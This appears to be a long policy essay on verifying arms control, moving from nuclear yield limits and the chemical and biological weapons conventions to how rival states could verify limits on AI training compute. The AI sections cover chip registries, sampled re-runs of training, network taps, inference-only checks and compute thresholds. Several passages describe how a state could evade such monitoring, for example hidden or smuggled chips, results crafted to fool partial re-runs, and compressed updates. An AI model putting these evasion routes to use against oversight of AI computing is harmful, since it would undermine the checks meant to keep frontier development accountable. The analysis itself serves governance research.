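In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his negotiators raised this to 150 overnight because the defence secretary insisted. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that foreign seismometers could have monitored any of these limits. They think Washington chose the highest because it interfered least with American weapons. The limit took effect only in 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test larger warheads.

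To estimate a yield from abroad, seismologists first calculate the magnitude of the shock:

*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*

*A* is the height of the largest of the first waves to arrive, *T* is the duration of one wave and *C* corrects for distance. They average the result over many stations and convert it into a yield, *q*, using a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *q* + *bias correction*

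The United States had fitted its formula to its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the shock, but the rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is cold and transmits it well. The same bomb therefore looks larger in Kazakhstan, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

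In 1976 the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well over the limit. Its scientific panel accepted in 1977 that the formula needed a correction, but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The uncorrected formula overestimated the Alaskan test by a factor of 3.75. Because the scale is logarithmic, half the correction would reduce that factor only to its square root, 1.94. The 80-kiloton test, at little more than half the limit, would then be estimated at 155 kilotons and look like a violation.

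Between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed the charges to geology. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best yield estimates above 150 kilotons, but so did about as many American tests when measured the same way. It concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with compliance. Van der Vink directed that study, so his later article with Paine is not independent support for it. But scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had reached the same conclusion from their own statistics.

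Besides the bias, there was a random error, which officials put at a factor of two. This meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had only a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less, and the same chance of being measured at over 600, but some officials spoke as if the error let the Soviet Union test at 300 without being caught. Seismologists could reduce the random error by combining different kinds of wave. With *n* independent methods, each uncertain by a factor *K*, the combined factor is *K*<sup>1/√*n*</sup>, so two methods reduce a factor of 2 to 1.6 and three reduce it to 1.5.

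The Americans needed the true yields of some explosions at the Soviet site to remove any bias from their estimates, because combining methods would not remove it. The treaty required both sides to exchange such data, but only after ratification. The Senate would not ratify it, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

President Reagan asked for on-site measurements. In a method called CORRTEX, engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The US government expected the method to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could be about as accurate once the site was calibrated, without foreigners attending every test.

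In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear test on its territory. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States in violation, while Soviet seismometers gave 140. Both governments accepted that the test was legal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits these experiments with making ratification possible in December 1990. A new protocol provided for on-site measurement and seismic monitoring of all tests planned above 50 kilotons.

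Van der Vink and Paine see the dispute as a delaying tactic by officials who opposed a complete test ban, since CORRTEX is useless for finding secret tests. They quote a former defence official who said the same. Meanwhile, the limit was becoming less useful because more accurate missiles needed smaller warheads and designers learned to predict large yields from small tests. Between 1976 and 1990, the two countries carried out about 500 explosions under a treaty that restricted only the size of each one.

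### Chemical and biological weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Three lists, called schedules, specify chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. The listed chemicals range from nerve agents with almost no civilian use to chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

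The general ban also covers chemicals that are not on the lists. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not listed. The ban still made this use illegal, and governments added Novichoks to the lists the following year. But the lists matter for detection. Chlorine is not on them because industry uses it widely, and investigators found that Syrian forces dropped it on towns after Syria had joined the convention. Inspectors have had more success with declared stockpiles, and in 2023 they confirmed that the last of these had been destroyed.

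The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bases its ban on purpose. States may not hold germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But the convention has no list of banned agents and no inspectors, and a state that suspects another can complain only to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write this convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992, after defectors had described it. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat institutes in 1991 and saw equipment that alarmed them,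 but their hosts had a civilian explanation for most of it. The Soviet case shows that a ban based on purpose may not restrain a state that expects no inspection, but it is weaker evidence that inspection would have solved the problem.

From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators said the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Supporters of the protocol replied that the United States had itself pressed for weaker visits. Other governments also had objections, particularly over export controls. The talks required consensus, so the American refusal ended them.

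The American argument had a real basis. A small sample of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity within days or weeks, so a state does not need a stockpile, and the accounting that works for plutonium is of little use for bacteria.

### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe ask why states accept inspection of some technologies and not others. They start from the transparency-security trade-off that Vaynman had described with Coe, and argue that its severity depends on two features of the technology. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two are hard to tell apart. The second is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more a close look reveals secrets that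 have nothing to do with the agreement.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles after 1970) | States rely on their own intelligence or restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Low distinguishability** | States accept close inspection (nuclear material) | "Dead zone", where agreements fail (cyber weapons, satellites after 1970) |

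Vaynman and Volpe apply their theory to 24 technologies, some in more than one period, and judge that 23 of the 29 resulting cases strongly support it. Since they rated both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, the technologies that changed over time are stronger evidence than the total. In 1967 governments could agree to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections because military and civilian spacecraft were easy to tell apart. Later, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Missiles, by contrast, became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched both from similar pads, but by 1970 its missiles were in silos. Vaynman and Volpe think the move to silos, more than better satellites, made SALT I possible. The silos and the better satellites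 came at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

Nuclear safeguards fit the theory well. A civilian enrichment plant looks like a military one, but inspecting it reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they raised no broader security concerns.

The test ban fits the theory less well. A nuclear explosion for digging a canal looks much like a weapons test, yet negotiators did not have to tell them apart, because a companion treaty of 1976 applied the 150-kiloton limit to every individual explosion, whatever its purpose. The later dispute was over the accuracy of a measurement and whether the US government wanted a test ban at all. The theory excludes such political motives by design.

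The chemical and biological conventions are the hardest cases for Vaynman and Volpe's theory. Vaynman and Volpe give modern chemical and biological technology the same ratings: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet they place biology in the dead zone and chemistry among the technologies that states can inspect. The ratings alone cannot explain why the chemical convention has inspectors and the biological one does not. A finer scale might, since germs are easier to hide and faster to produce than tons of nerve agent. Timing may also have mattered, because the Soviet Union still refused foreign inspectors when the biological convention was signed in 1972 but had accepted them by the time the chemical one was signed in 1993.

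Vaynman and Volpe predict "insurmountable challenges" for AI. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike and to spread through the armed forces and the economy, which would put AI in the dead zone. This prediction is an extrapolation, especially for chips, because they excluded microprocessors from their cases as mere components of weapons. The same chip can train a targeting system or a translation tool, but a limit on all large training runs, whatever their purpose, would avoid the need to tell these uses apart, as the 1976 treaty did for explosions. Such a limit would also restrict harmless civilian work, and inspectors would still need some access to military data centres, so the disclosure problem would remain.

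Finished models look more like the biological case. Their owners can copy them in minutes and adapt a civilian model for military use, and a close inspection could reveal what the model can do for an army. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour with visible effects instead of what each side possesses. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for some military uses of AI, but probably not for a model that can carry out AI research unaided, because the response could easily come too late.

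## How could one state measure another's AI computing?

An inspector checking a limit on large training runs would need to know each model's training compute, the total number of operations used to train it. The inspector could calculate this from a description of the model or from the chips that trained it.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

A language model learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips run the text through the model and then work backwards to adjust its weights, which engineers also call parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. This gives the first formula:

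*training compute* ≈ 6 × *parameters* × *training tokens*

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, and training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so the total was about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The second formula uses the hardware:

*training compute* = *chips* × *peak speed* × *utilisation* × *time*

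Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, utilisation of about 40% is normal for a large training run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Sixteen H100s, which fit in two servers, would need about two years at full speed to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and about five years at 40% utilisation. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could train the model in about 68 days.

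Only the developer can see the exact figures for the first formula, but an outsider with access to the building can count chips and days. If the two results roughly agree, the verifier has some reason to believe the declaration. If the chips could have done far more work than the declared model needed, the developer has to explain what else the chips did.

### Where the count is ambiguous

The formulas look more exact than they are. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, from 2024, has both complications. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it largely with 8-bit arithmetic on 14.8 trillion tokens. The main run took about 2.66 million chip-hours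 on H800s, which have the same peak speeds as the H100 for this kind of arithmetic. An inspector could get four different answers:

| Method | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters in use × tokens | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 6 × all parameters × tokens | 6.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Chip-hours at 40% of the 16-bit peak | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Chip-hours at 40% of the 8-bit peak | 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

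The second answer is wrong because the chips never performed most of those operations. The gap between the last two is harder to remove, because the inspector has to know which number format the developer used and how efficiently.

If developers train a model on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written, an agreement has to define whether the computing used to write that text counts. Suppose a developer has a model with 400 billion parameters write 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth, and trains a new model with 100 billion parameters on it. Writing the text takes about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, at two per parameter per token. Training the new model takes 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. If the agreement counts only the training, it leaves out 93% of the computing.

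Developers also run many experiments and abandon some large runs. DeepSeek's published total left out its earlier research and experiments. Leaving such work out of an agreement's count would encourage developers to do more of it, but including it would require a rule for dividing a shared experiment among several models. Negotiators could settle all of these questions with counting rules, as they did for missile warheads, but the verifier would still have to find out whether the discarded runs and synthetic data existed.

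### Why count chips?

Training also uses electricity, data and algorithms, but chips are easier to count in a useful way. According to the United Nations, this is partly because inspectors can measure computing hardware by its speed, memory and connections between devices, and because only a few companies own enough of it for the largest projects. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a registry of new chips could begin at a small number of factories.

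An electricity meter cannot show whether the power went to AI or to something else, and newer chips do more arithmetic with each unit of energy, so the same electricity use can mean very different amounts of computing. Algorithms have no natural unit of measurement, and an engineer can memorize one and take it to another country. Data is just as easy to copy.

Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They would do both, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable because developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several sites work on one model. A violator may therefore not need a single large building that a satellite could spot.

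A chip count sets an upper limit on what a state could have computed. To find out what the state actually computed, the verifier has to carry out the four tasks in Baker and colleagues' scheme: confirm the declared work, test the declared models, account for the known chips and rule out hidden ones.

### Confirming the declared work

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that verifiers repeat small parts of a training run. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and gives the verifier a fingerprint of each saved copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Later the verifier picks an interval at random. A computer starts from the weights saved at the beginning of that interval, repeats the training with the declared data and code, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end. The developer can't secretly change the saved weights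 afterwards, because the verifier already holds their fingerprints.

The verifier does not need to repeat much. If a share *f* of the intervals is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false interval is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5% of the intervals are false, 60 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are false, 60 checks give a 45% chance, and the verifier needs about 300 to reach 95%. Sampling is therefore much better at finding large violations than small ones, which suits a limit on large training runs.

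The calculation assumes that a check always recognises a false interval. But chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so an honest repeat may not match exactly. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could try to keep false results within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an open research problem. The repeat also uses the developer's most valuable secrets, so the two sides need a computer that both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

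Network taps, which are devices that record what passes through the cables between chips, give the verifier evidence that does not come from the developer's own files. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the developer keeps the readable records and the verifier receives only commitments to them, which work like the fingerprints above. The verifier can later demand a random selection of the records. The developer enters these into a secure computer, which releases only an answer in a format agreed beforehand. The only parts both sides must trust are simple analogue ones, which either side can inspect.

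The chips could also provide the evidence themselves, by keeping a signed log of the code they run. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually give the smallest margin of error. But the verifier has to trust the chip's maker not to have built in a secret way around the log, and the United States and China would each be reluctant to trust chips designed in the other country. Anyone who extracted a chip's private key could also forge its signature.

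### Checking the declared model

Once the verifier has confirmed a model's history, it can check compliance with a limit on training compute just by calculating the compute used from the declared code and data. Other rules require tests of the model itself, and the verifier must then confirm that the tested model is the one in use.

Some AI chips already offer a sealed area where only code approved by both parties can run and neither party can see the other's secrets. The verifier could load confidential test questions, and the developer confidential weights. Comparing the fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the weights in daily use would show whether the developer had substituted different ones for the test. Scher and Thiergart warn that today's chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state, the kind of attacker that an agreement between states would have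 to guard against.

### Accounting for the known chips

An honest account of one training run says nothing about what the chips did for the rest of the year. Compute accounting deals with this by the same kind of subtraction that nuclear inspectors use:

*unaccounted computing* = *what the known chips could have done* − *what the declared work required*

If the result is too small for a violation, the verifier doesn't need to know what happened in the gaps.

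As with plutonium, the problem is measurement error in a large total. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s that could run at 40% utilisation, but its owner claims that the declared work was hard to run efficiently and reached only 35%. The missing five percentage points amount to about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a month. In three months, the owner could secretly do as much computing as it took to train Llama 3.1 405B, while the declared work went ahead as reported. The verifier therefore has to know how efficiently the declared work could have run, and Baker and colleagues list estimating this among the unsolved problems.

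Power meters help a little. They can show that chips stood idle, and a declared job should draw a predictable amount of power. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish training from other work if a state were trying to disguise the training. Inspectors who briefly saw the code could confirm that a job was as declared, record its power use and compare later readings with that record.

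Distributed training also makes it risky to exempt small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of several groups of about 5,000 chips that together carry out one large training run. But including more sites raises the cost of the scheme and exposes more unrelated work to the verifier.

### Finding hidden chips

Violators can avoid all of these checks by using chips that the verifier does not know about. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that unmonitored computing undermines nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research.

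Registering new chips at the factory is fairly easy, but millions are already in use. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has an appendix on ways to locate and monitor existing chips. In the simplest, a state declares its chips and lets inspectors count them. Cameras can then show whether anyone removes them.

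New chips could report their location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The method reveals only a rough position, which makes it easier for a secretive state to accept. Here too, a thief who copied the chip's private key could answer from somewhere else.

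Recent smuggling shows how far governments are from a complete registry. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing in the country. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The Chinese government may know where many of these chips are, but the United States would have to be convinced that China had declared them all.

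A secret data centre needs builders, engineers and researchers, any of whom might reveal what instruments miss. As an invented example, suppose that 200 people know about a site and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because fear or loyalty can keep a whole workforce silent, as it did for years in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as ready to use but, for this reason, of unclear effectiveness.

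Satellites are most useful for detecting large sites. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 16,384 of them can need more than 11 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. The same chips spread over forty ordinary buildings would be much harder to spot.

### Checking only inference

Some researchers would start by checking that known chips only run approved models and do no training, which is a simpler claim than "this state trained nothing above the limit". *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) calls this approach inference-only verification and describes growing interest in it among specialists.

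A ban on all training on monitored chips is probably easier to verify than a limit on training, for the same reason that the INF Treaty's ban on missiles was easier to verify than a ceiling. Under a ban, nobody has to add up operations or decide how to count synthetic data. The verifier can keep a short list of approved models. To check an answer, a trusted computer runs the approved model on the same input and compares the outputs.

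Inference also needs much less communication than training, in which chips working on the same model have to share updates. A full update can be as large as the model, which is a terabyte for a model with a trillion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers. A text answer takes up a few kilobytes. A group of chips limited to sending 10 megabytes a second could still serve a great many users, but sending one full update would take about 28 hours, and training requires many thousands of updates. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need physical access to install these connection limits but would not have to see any code.

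A developer could get around such a limit by sharing updates less often and compressing them. Shrinking each update to a hundredth of its size would cut the time needed to send it from 28 hours to 17 minutes. Researchers have already trained models with such methods, but it is unclear how well they work across the thousands of separate groups that a frontier model might need.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore proposes further obstacles. One is to erase the chips' memory every few minutes, so a partly trained model disappears before anyone can move it. Another is to recompute enough of the outputs to leave almost no room for smuggled data. Its author guesses that any one of these would stop training with current methods, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, unless AI greatly sped up the research. That exception matters a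 lot because the agreement is meant to prevent AI from speeding up research in this way.

Lui sees some use in inference-only checks but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into them. They suit a complete pause on training. Verifying training is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue under agreed limits. The input clause proposed for the two rival states, which allows any model below N operations, requires verifying training, because inference-only checks would in effect set N at zero.

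A pause on training would not stop all progress. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, considers a rule that companies use all their computing to serve outside customers. It notes that companies could still generate data for later training, and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run. The line between training a model and running it, which is called inference, is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and developers then train it on the successful ones. Making the attempts is inference, and it can use much of the computing.

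A sensible compromise might be to verify inference first and add training later. A comment in the discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends this order, with audits of finished models until training checks are ready.

### Plan A

The most detailed scheme to combine these tools is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* presents this recommendation as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. According to Lui, the plan would verify inference first and training later.

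Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, explains how the two countries would find the chips. They would jointly control the few companies and factories that can design and make AI chips, and have auditors check that new chips went only to licensed customers. They would trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres. The planners estimate that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Almost all the chips would then move to licensed sites, or "whitesites", where each country could inspect the other's work.

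A state with 10 million H100s could hide the remaining 1.5%, or 150,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, these could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in just over a week. Plan A relies on the declared projects having about 65 times as much computing power as a hidden one. It calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. Better methods could shorten that time. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once university-scale hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, rivals will no longer be able to verify an agreement.

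The 98.5% figure looks optimistic given what outsiders know now. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the remaining 1.5% would be about 30,000. The estimated range for smuggled chips alone spans more than 40 times that number. Inspections and sales records would narrow the range considerably, but only if the Chinese government cooperated and the records were not falsified. The plan also assumes that both countries would agree to move nearly all their chips to places where a rival can watch them, a far greater disclosure than any in the missile treaties.

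### How ready are the tools?

Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart describe a mixture of familiar methods and equipment that engineers have yet to finish:

| Tool | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Usable now | Need access to the data centres |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
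| National intelligence | In use for other treaties | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |
| Network taps | Could fit existing chips, but need more development | The strongest versions require new hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and partial re-running | Could fit existing chips, but need more development | Require trusted computers and reliable efficiency estimates |
| Signed logs from chips | Some of the security features are already common | Insecure chips may need replacing |

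Engineers have begun to build the unfinished monitoring tools. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the British company's pilot, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes samples of their work. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes both failures and successes. This is the right kind of test, because a tool that works for a cooperative owner may fail against a hostile one. Amodo Design's account gives no detection rates for either system.

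Amodo's first attempt to prove that a rack's memory had been erased reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. A scheme that wipes memory every few minutes would need a very large improvement on this, or racks with much less storage.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A will take one or two years to prepare. This is a supporter's estimate, as the blog's author had recently recommended grants to organisations building the technology. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research, though they thought engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years.

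Governments could act before the equipment is ready, but their measures would be more disruptive. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert (David (in Somerville), 2026), concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. An inspector can confirm that a building has no power without learning anything about the models inside. Once the equipment is ready, owners could switch their chips back on.

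## How closely does a limit on training compute follow the danger?

An agreement would count training operations because models trained with more of them have usually been more capable. How well a limit on them works depends on how consistently this holds.

### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, start from scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes. As training compute grows, a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls along a smooth curve. Models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals.

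A developer knows approximately how much compute a training run will use before it starts. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says it would prefer to limit capabilities directly. It proposes limiting compute instead because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain by the time anyone can test it.

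A high limit also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. MIRI estimates that a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations costs around a million dollars. At the same rate, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> would cost around a hundred million, which few organisations can afford.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look, and they warn against basing safety measures on it alone. MIRI would use it to ban models outright. If a filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to run some unnecessary tests, but a ban set at the wrong level either stops useful work or permits the model it was meant to prevent.

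### Limits in law and in MIRI's draft treaty

| Rule | Training operations | What applies above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10<sup>22</sup> | Developers need approval in advance and accept monitoring |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban on new training runs |
| European Union's AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Developers notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft |
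| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Transparency duties, which also depend on the company's revenue |

The draft treaty would also ban post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run, above 10<sup>23</sup> operations. None of the existing laws bans anything because of its training compute. MIRI's ban on main runs starts at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union requires tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that several near-frontier models of 2025 were only slightly above that limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

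Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and could not rule out another 22. It estimated that two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10<sup>26</sup>, though it calls the figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. The list runs only to about the middle of 2025, so the totals must now be higher. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the European limit within months. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028.

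Outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds a limit on training compute. Many developers publish too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI inferred some of its compute figures from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A law can require developers to report how much compute they used, but a treaty between rivals would need the checks on chips and training records described in the previous section.

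The European limit dates from 2023, and France and Germany have pushed to raise it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). *Article 51* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission change the number as algorithms and hardware improve, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. Raising the limit makes sense if it is meant to pick out a few leading models. But a treaty meant to keep a capability out of reach would have to lower its limit over time, because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute.

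### Small models that beat large ones

The researcher Sara Hooker has argued in an essay that training compute is a poor guide to capability and a worse one to risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on the essay, points out that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Cleaner data, better architecture and fine-tuning can improve a model without a larger training run.

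The gap between the two models is smaller in operations than in parameters. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, and MIRI's ban would forbid only the weaker one.

Hooker's point about risk is harder to answer. The harm a model can do also depends on its training data, its safeguards and where people use it. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, therefore set a limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general limit. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute are dangerous and would leave them to other rules. The problem is smaller for an agreement about models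 that can carry out AI research, because that ability is broad and has so far come from large models.

### How fast do better methods erode a limit?

Algorithmic progress is improvement in method that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers often express it through effective compute:

*effective compute* = *efficiency gain* × *training compute*

In 2024 Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 8.4 months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Their 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 6.3 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the 8.4-month estimate.

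Most of the estimates based on newer models are higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher traced the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach each level of capability. It fell by a factor of between 16 and 60 a year, depending on how Scher combined the levels. Allowing for other evidence, Scher expected it to fall by a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks that threefold is too low but that the measured rates are too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests.

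In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author, Anson Ho, also led the 2024 study.

Other methods give lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6-fold when training data and model size stay the same. This does not necessarily contradict the higher figures, since Ho now thinks that most of the gain may have come from better data.

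All these estimates rest on thin evidence. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month for a year, training would become more than 200 million times as efficient, which is absurd. Ho also accepts a criticism that one of his later estimates could be up to nine times too high because it assumed that every company had equally good methods.

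The range matters a great deal to anyone choosing a limit. This is what a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could achieve, measured by the operations it would have taken with the methods in use when the agreement began:

| Yearly gain | After one year | After three years | Time to match a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 13 years |
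| 3× | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.7 years |
| 10× | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.7 years |
| 20× | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.1 years |

If training efficiency kept improving at the historical rate, after three years a run at MIRI's limit would achieve what initially took 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well above the European limit. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a run at MIRI's limit would match Grok 4's training run in less than three years.

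The table is more reliable for capabilities that already exist. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how little compute developers need to reproduce what a larger model has already done. Surpassing the best existing model with little compute is a different problem. The last row is about matching a model trained with 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and nobody has trained one yet.

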